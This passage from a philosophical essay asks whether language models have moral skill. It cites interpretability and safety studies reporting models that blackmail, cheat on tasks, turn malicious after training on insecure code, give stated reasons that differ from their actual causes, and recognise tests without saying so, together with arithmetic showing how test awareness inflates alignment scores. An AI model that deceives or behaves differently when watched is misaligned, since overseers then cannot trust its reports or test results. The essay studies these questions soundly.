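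These results are strong evidence against the idea that the model stores a separate answer for each situation, because one internal change affected its conduct in quite different situations. But desperation and calm are not moral reasons. Increasing calm made the model less likely to blackmail someone but more likely to flatter a frightened person, so it doesn't simply improve the model's judgment. Calm affects how well the model acts, as a steady hand affects how well a surgeon operates, but it isn't moral knowledge.

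Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and don't claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, asks what more these states would need to serve the functions that emotions serve in people. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, assesses them against Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Zare finds strong evidence for use, at least in the weak sense that the states affect behavior, but only partial evidence for coherence and not enough for uniformity. Accuracy has no direct equivalent, since an emotion isn't true or false. The closest equivalent is whether the emotion fits the situation, and deciding that takes a moral judgment that nobody can make just by inspecting the activations.

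### Narrow training, broad effects

Other evidence for shared internal states comes from emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said AI should enslave humanity. On a small set of selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time. The effect didn't appear when the users in the examples said they wanted flawed code for a computer security class.

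If the model were a lookup table, rewriting its entries about code would leave its other entries unchanged. The spread to other topics suggests that the training altered something that many answers depend on. Researchers at OpenAI later found internal features that seemed to correspond to badly behaved characters, and steering one of them could produce or suppress the misconduct. Zare cites related work on steering character traits as a sign that a model's persona is an adjustable setting rather than a commitment the model maintains for itself.

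A persona falls short of moral understanding, since a state that amounts to "answer as a villain would" contains nothing about who will get hurt or why that matters. But it doesn't rule out moral skill either. In a new case, the model still has to work out what a wise adviser would say, or what would do the most damage if it is playing a clever villain. Aristotle thought that a doctor's craft included the power to harm, and the persona may only determine whether the model uses whatever skill it has to help or to harm.

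### Stated reasons and actual causes

When Sofroniew's group boosted desperation in the adding task, the model cheated more often, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. Someone who read only the text would have missed one of the causes of the cheating. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more serious danger, that a model interviewing job candidates might decide partly by race or gender and give quite different reasons for its choices. Kasat and colleagues cite an argument that a model's written reasoning is closer to a learned style than to a faithful record of deliberation.

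This problem may be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers have begun to translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers train the two copies together to make the rebuilding as exact as possible. They used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases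 where it believed it was being tested but didn't say so. That matters for moral skill because an adviser who is kind only when she thinks an examiner is listening may not be responding to people's needs. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

None of these experiments traced a moral verdict back to the reason the model gave for it. Researchers could try this by giving a model a moral case and intervening on its internal states. If the model's stated reason for keeping Leonard's keys is that he might kill someone, they could weaken the internal state that represents danger. If the model still keeps the keys, but hands them over when they weaken the state that represents breaking hotel policy, the danger probably wasn't its reason.

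An inaccurate explanation wouldn't by itself show that the model lacked skill. A good nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse but be wrong about how she could tell. The actual cause of the judgment matters more. The nurse's judgment was sound if she was responding to the patient's breathing, but not if she was responding to his accent.

### Does moral skill require character?

Zare argues that a system could have functional emotions and still lack character, which requires three further things.

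A system has regulatory embodiment if its continued working depends on internal conditions that also change what it does. For example, a robot can ignore a message that its battery is low, but it will stop when the battery is empty. Zare thinks that this gives a system something at stake. Moral skill doesn't obviously require it, since a clerk who is in no danger herself can see that Leonard shouldn't drive. Véliz would disagree because she thinks that moral judgment requires feeling, whereas Zare's account is neutral about consciousness.

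Character also requires continuity over time. On Zare's account, people become brave by facing fear repeatedly, and they feel regret about things they remember doing. A stored transcript isn't enough for character, because past events must change how the system evaluates new ones. Skill needs much less continuity. The promise to Leonard at six still has to count at nine, but a transcript could provide the necessary record.

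The last requirement is an integrated self-model, which ties the system's history to values that persist when the wording changes and when nobody is there to approve. Zare cites a 2024 study in which the values that models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer. Moral skill requires part of this self-model. A hotel clerk's judgment wouldn't be dependable if her concern for safety faded after an hour of small talk, and she also needs to know her own limits well enough to call a doctor when a guest collapses. But she can apply the hotel's standards well without regarding them as her own.

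Zare also draws a distinction within practical wisdom that applies to skill, between reading a situation correctly and acting well on that reading. Two clerks might follow the same policy of keeping keys from anyone unfit to drive. When a diabetic guest becomes confused, both keep his keys, but one thinks he is drunk and the other knows he needs sugar. An observer who saw only that decision couldn't tell the clerks apart, but a probe might reveal a similar misreading in a model.

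Zare also proposes a test for whether good conduct comes from a stable disposition. Researchers would push a model's activity away from its normal state, keep it there for some time, then stop and see whether the model returned to behaving well in new contexts. They would compare it with a second model that behaved equally well in ordinary tests only because its prompt told it to. If both recovered in the same way, the test would not distinguish them. Recovery wouldn't prove virtue, since a cruel disposition can be just as stable.

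### What would a complete account settle?

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model reaches a moral verdict. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but this has proved difficult. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Its tools for translating activations into text already help with monitoring, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

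Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the tangles that discouraged researchers came mostly from fixable faults in early networks and tools. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers may eventually be able to trace how a model reaches a verdict about Leonard's keys, from the first mention of whisky to the final word.

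Even knowing exactly how a model works wouldn't by itself settle whether it had moral skill. Philosophers know exactly how Block's machine works, because Block specified its mechanism, but they still disagree about whether it has a mind. No further facts about the mechanism would resolve that disagreement.

The same could happen with a real model. Researchers might trace all its verdicts about dangerous driving and find that the model is fractured, with one mechanism for alcohol and drugs, one for tiredness and one for illness. It would then have less moral skill, by the functional specification, than a model with a single concern for safety. A pure reliabilist would care about the three mechanisms only as a clue to where the model might fail, and Véliz would say that none of them amounts to valuing anyone's life. The experiment can show that there are three mechanisms, but researchers would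 need a theory of skill to judge whether that is too many.

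## If the outputs were always right, would the workings matter?

An engineer may expect to find a single concern for safety in a model and find three mechanisms instead. She may ask why that matters if the model always gives the right answer. Suppose the owner of Leonard's hotel learns that the robot at her front desk is a lookup table, and that it will never make a moral mistake. She has no reason to replace it, supervise it more closely or warn her guests. If she learned instead that it had a clerk's judgment, she would run the desk the same way.

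A deflationist about moral skill can accept everything Block said about his machine. They can also accept that the table and the clerk work differently, and that perhaps only the clerk deserves to be called skilled. But they claim that this difference doesn't affect what anyone should do, so people who build, buy or regulate AI can ignore it. This position is stronger than insisting that skill is just dependable success, because it doesn't rely on a particular meaning of "skill".

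### Ethical behaviorism

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), defended a related view about moral status. A being has moral status if there are ethical limits on how others may treat it, as there are with a dog. Danaher argued that if a robot consistently behaves much as a dog does, people should grant it the status they grant the dog. He called this view ethical behaviorism, but it differs from the behaviorism that Block attacked. Danaher allows that pain may be more than pain behavior, and that the capacity to feel it may be what gives a dog its moral status. He argues that behavior has to be sufficient evidence of pain because nobody can observe another creature's pain directly.

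If a dog's yelps are reason enough to be kind to it, people who want to be consistent must either be kind to a robot that yelps in the same circumstances or reconsider what yelping shows about dogs. A reviewer asked Danaher what people would owe to a confirmed zombie, a being known to have no experiences despite behaving like a person. He answered that no one could confirm this, because no evidence could outweigh the behavior.

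The argument is much weaker when applied to skill. Anyone with the right tools can open a machine and see that it is searching a list, whereas nobody can tell whether a dog is in pain by opening it up. So we could confirm that something is a lookup table even if we could never confirm that something is a zombie. Danaher also counts brain activity as behavior, because scientists can observe and record it. If a machine's internal activity counts too, then the table and the clerk behave differently, and an ethical behaviorist can credit the clerk with skill without crediting the table.

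Danaher imagines someone whose spouse of twenty years turns out to be an alien with a silicon-based body. He thinks it would be remarkably cruel to deny the spouse moral status because of this. But suppose the spouse turned out instead to have won every chess game using a hidden earpiece. The spouse would deserve as much consideration as before, but would no longer seem good at chess.

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that ethical behaviourism works best as an inference to the best explanation. When someone hits a dog, it cries out, shrinks away and later avoids that person, and the best explanation is that it felt pain. Smids imagines a robot that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when struck and wags its tail like a dog. The robot resembles no real animal closely enough for a simple comparison, but an ability to feel might still best explain its behavior.

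Smids adds that if behavior is evidence because of what best explains it, then facts about a robot's design and its designers' intentions are evidence too. The same is true of moral advice. A wise reply to the man with the ailing mother is some evidence of good judgment, but weaker evidence once a reader learns that the developers had loaded the system with a counsellor's letters. Danaher had answered a similar objection by arguing that evolution and selective breeding also shape animals to serve certain ends. That is a good answer to someone who thinks that nothing designed could have a mind, but it doesn't help when the design better explains the behavior.

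### Judging models by what they do

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy 2025) takes a similar approach to deciding whether language models are fit for use, and proposes ten criteria. Brophy assumes that the models have no moral understanding, and treats moral competence as a matter of whether they reliably act much as a human moral agent would. Brophy calls this functionalism, but it differs from the functionalism that defines mental states by how they affect one another.

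| Criterion | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Act in line with widely accepted moral principles |
| Context sensitivity | Adjust to the people, culture and situation involved |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a set of values in spite of biases in its training data |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge uncertainty and reasonable disagreement |
| Systemic resilience | Behave well even when people try to manipulate it |
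| Trustworthiness | Build a record that justifies relying on it |
| Corrigibility | Improve when people correct it |
| Partial transparency | Give useful, if incomplete, insight into its decisions |
| Functional autonomy | Handle difficult tasks without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | Respond well to new dilemmas and criticize bad norms |

The hotel robot would do well on nearly all of these. It would be hard to correct, but it would never need to be. It could even be partly transparent in Brophy's sense, because he accepts "sound confabulation", an explanation that justifies a decision well but may not describe what caused it. Brophy points out that people, too, often judge first and find their reasons afterwards.

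However, Brophy also expects such explanations to help developers find "moral bugs", and a confabulation could hide one. Suppose a guest has been drinking, and a model refuses to give him his keys because of his accent but cites the drinking as its reason. A developer who read that explanation would see nothing to fix.

Brophy expects critics to call all this moral fakery, like an actor playing a virtuous person. He accepts the comparison, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. But to do that, the actor must either follow a script, which will run out, or work out for himself what a virtuous person would do in each new situation. An actor who could always work this out would have a great deal of moral skill, even though he lacked virtue. Brophy's criteria include good responses to new dilemmas, which require this kind of improvisation. So outside the imaginary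 case of a complete table, a system that met all the criteria would probably have some moral skill.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. He compares the judge in a Turing test to a judge on a television cooking contest, who responds to the dish rather than to how the chef made it. Still, he urges people to be incredulous judges, who probe a system for weaknesses, rather than credulous ones, who accept it after a friendly conversation. Google's AI overview, for example, once told him that the actor David Alan Grier was also an associate professor of science and technology policy, because it had merged two men with the same name.

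Rapaport is right that how people regard a system has consequences even when they are mistaken about it. A lonely man who takes a chatbot for a wise friend may get into serious trouble by following its advice. But how people regard a system can depend on what they know about its workings. Rapaport quotes Turing's remark that people are less tempted to see intelligence in a machine once they can explain and predict what it does. Rapaport's advice to be skeptical also makes sense only because the output may be wrong.

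### Cases nobody has seen

Anyone who relies on a system is predicting that it will do well in cases that haven't come up yet. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recent research on models' moral reasoning is largely about the "missing 9s", the difference between a system that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 99.99% of the time.

Testing alone is a slow way to establish very high reliability. A system that makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test cases without any (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 3,000 cases is therefore only fairly good evidence that a system's error rate is below one in 1,000. At that rate, a system that advised a million people would give about 1,000 of them seriously bad advice.

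Even this calculation assumes that later cases resemble the ones in the test. Suppose a model gives a city hospital excellent recommendations about which patients should receive liver transplants. It gives low priority to patients who have missed appointments, because in the city those patients tend not to take the drugs that protect a new liver. Then a rural hospital adopts the model. Many patients there miss appointments because they live three hours away and have no car, and the model starts turning people down for being poor. The city hospital's record didn't reveal this problem, but someone who knew that the model relied on missed appointments could have predicted it.

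This is why Haas and colleagues think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, they say that assessing competence is critical for predicting what a model will do, establishing appropriate public trust and justifying moral attributions.

The deflationist can reply that the workings matter for prediction only as a clue to future outputs. That is true, but the deflationist then gives up the practical part of the position, because the hospital has to ask how the model reaches its recommendations. A better reply is that skill isn't always the best basis for prediction. If a job involves only 200 possible situations, an inspector can read all 200 entries in a table and know exactly what it will do. She can't be as sure of a skilled clerk, who might be tired or distracted.

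### Models that recognize tests

A system might also behave well because it can tell that someone is testing it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, citing the newer model's system card, OpenAI's description of its abilities and risks. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes the two models' similar scores on most of the alignment tests as a sign that developers are losing ground.

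Test scores could mislead if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of real cases but never in a test it recognizes. If it recognizes 90% of tests and treats the rest like real cases, testers will see bad behavior 1% of the time. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 99% of tests, they will see it 0.1% of the time. The score has improved tenfold, although the successor treats real users no better.

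OpenAI's finding makes good test results weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking. Recognizing a test isn't itself misconduct, and a hotel clerk who spots an inspector posing as a guest may still treat everyone equally well.

Danaher's account of deception has trouble with models that can recognize tests. He imagines a friend who limps into the office complaining of a sore leg. Seeing the friend run and jump the next day would be evidence that the limp was fake, whereas consistent limping would support the complaint. This works because the friend doesn't know when people are watching. A model good enough at recognizing tests would pass every consistency check it detected. Testers could try to make their tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, or they could look for signs of test recognition in the model's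 internal activity. Danaher's broad definition of behavior would allow the second approach, but then the system's internal workings are part of the evidence after all.

### If everyone knew the system was flawless

Both of these worries disappear if the system is behaviorally flawless and everyone knows it. A flawless system has no unseen cases in which it could fail, and it can't behave well only during tests, since its conduct when nobody is watching is also part of its behavior. But if people don't know that it is flawless, they still need a reason to rely on it, and its workings may provide one. The hotel owner could ignore how her robot worked only because, in the example, she had knowledge that no real owner could have.

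Even if everyone knew that a system's answers were always right, the claim that it has moral expertise could still be false, whether or not believing it harmed anyone. People who praise an adviser, learn from it or defer to its judgment may be assuming that it had reasons for its answers. Joshua May made a related point about current models when he told UAB Reporter that the language of moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

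Praise is the simplest case. Giving Jones a prize for his chess would be a mistake, and unfair to the grandmasters whose moves he copied. Praising the hotel robot for its judgment would also be a mistake, but it would do little harm. People may want their beliefs about the robot to be true, and the counsellor who wrote the entries may want the credit, but the mistake would not make the guests less safe.

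If both must be honest, the table and the clerk may not be able to give all the same answers. Suppose Leonard asks whether the danger to other people decided the matter. The clerk can truthfully say yes. If the table doesn't judge in light of such considerations, it would be misleading for the robot to say the same, and the right entry would be something like "No, I looked up what to do." A flawless table would therefore have to include answers denying the skill that its admirers credited it with. Even a confabulation that offers sound reasons can be a moral fault in itself if the system presents those reasons as the actual cause of its decision. How a system works therefore partly determines which outputs are right, at least when people ask it about itself.

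Deference is more important, because people's lives may depend on it. Suppose a flawless table decides who receives a liver, and it turns a man down. When he asks why, it prints an excellent justification. The justification didn't produce the decision, but he still has most of the protection that a decision based on reasons would have given him, because the table would have given a different answer if his condition had been different in a way that mattered. His doctors can also examine the justification and adopt it. Brophy would say that justification should be a public standard of performance, and this example supports that view well. We accept a judge's written ruling if it supports the verdict well, even if she first reached the verdict on a hunch.

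The man may still object that nobody weighed his case. It is reasonable to want someone to do so, especially when an institution has power over his life, but a doctor could do it by reviewing the decision. He might also want an adviser who cares whether he lives, but that is goodwill, which is separate from skill. Brophy notes that philosophers have tied trust to goodwill as well as competence, although his own criterion of trustworthiness measures only performance.

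### Which uses need more than right answers?

How much the workings matter depends on what people want from a system. The following comparison applies the arguments above to three uses.

| Use | If everyone knows it is flawless | If it is a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Right outputs are enough | It needs testing by people who are trying to fool it |
| Medical adviser | Right outputs are enough for good treatment, though patients may want someone to weigh their case | It needs a good record and evidence about what its advice depends on |
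| Moral teacher | Right outputs can convey answers and explanations, but the system's own method is no example to follow | It also needs evidence that its explanations match what drives its verdicts |

A safety filter, which blocks dangerous requests before they reach a model, needs moral skill least, since nobody wants to learn from it or be understood by it. But attackers look for the requests it gets wrong, so a filter that handles 99.9% of ordinary messages correctly may still fail on most of the messages an attacker designs. Its developers therefore have to know how it can fail, but they don't have to show that it judges anything.

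A medical adviser deals with a wide range of situations. Two patients with the same disease may want quite different things from the time they have left, and no test can include every combination of disease and wishes. A hospital has good reason to prefer an adviser that responds to what patients value over one that has the same test score but relies on their age or postcode, because the first is more likely to keep giving good advice when the mix of patients changes.

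The case for requiring skill is strongest for a moral teacher, but even there it has limits. Students can learn a lot about ethics from a book, even though a book understands nothing, and a flawless table would be like a very good book with a sound answer to every question they thought of asking. But they may also want to learn by seeing what an expert notices first in a hard case, what makes her hesitate and why she changes her mind. The table could print a description of how a good judge would proceed, but its own process is only matching entries, and following that would not help them.

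A further danger with a real model is that its explanations may not match what drives its verdicts, so it can justify a bad verdict as fluently as a good one. A student who learned mainly by reading those explanations might pick up both the mistake and a persuasive argument for it.
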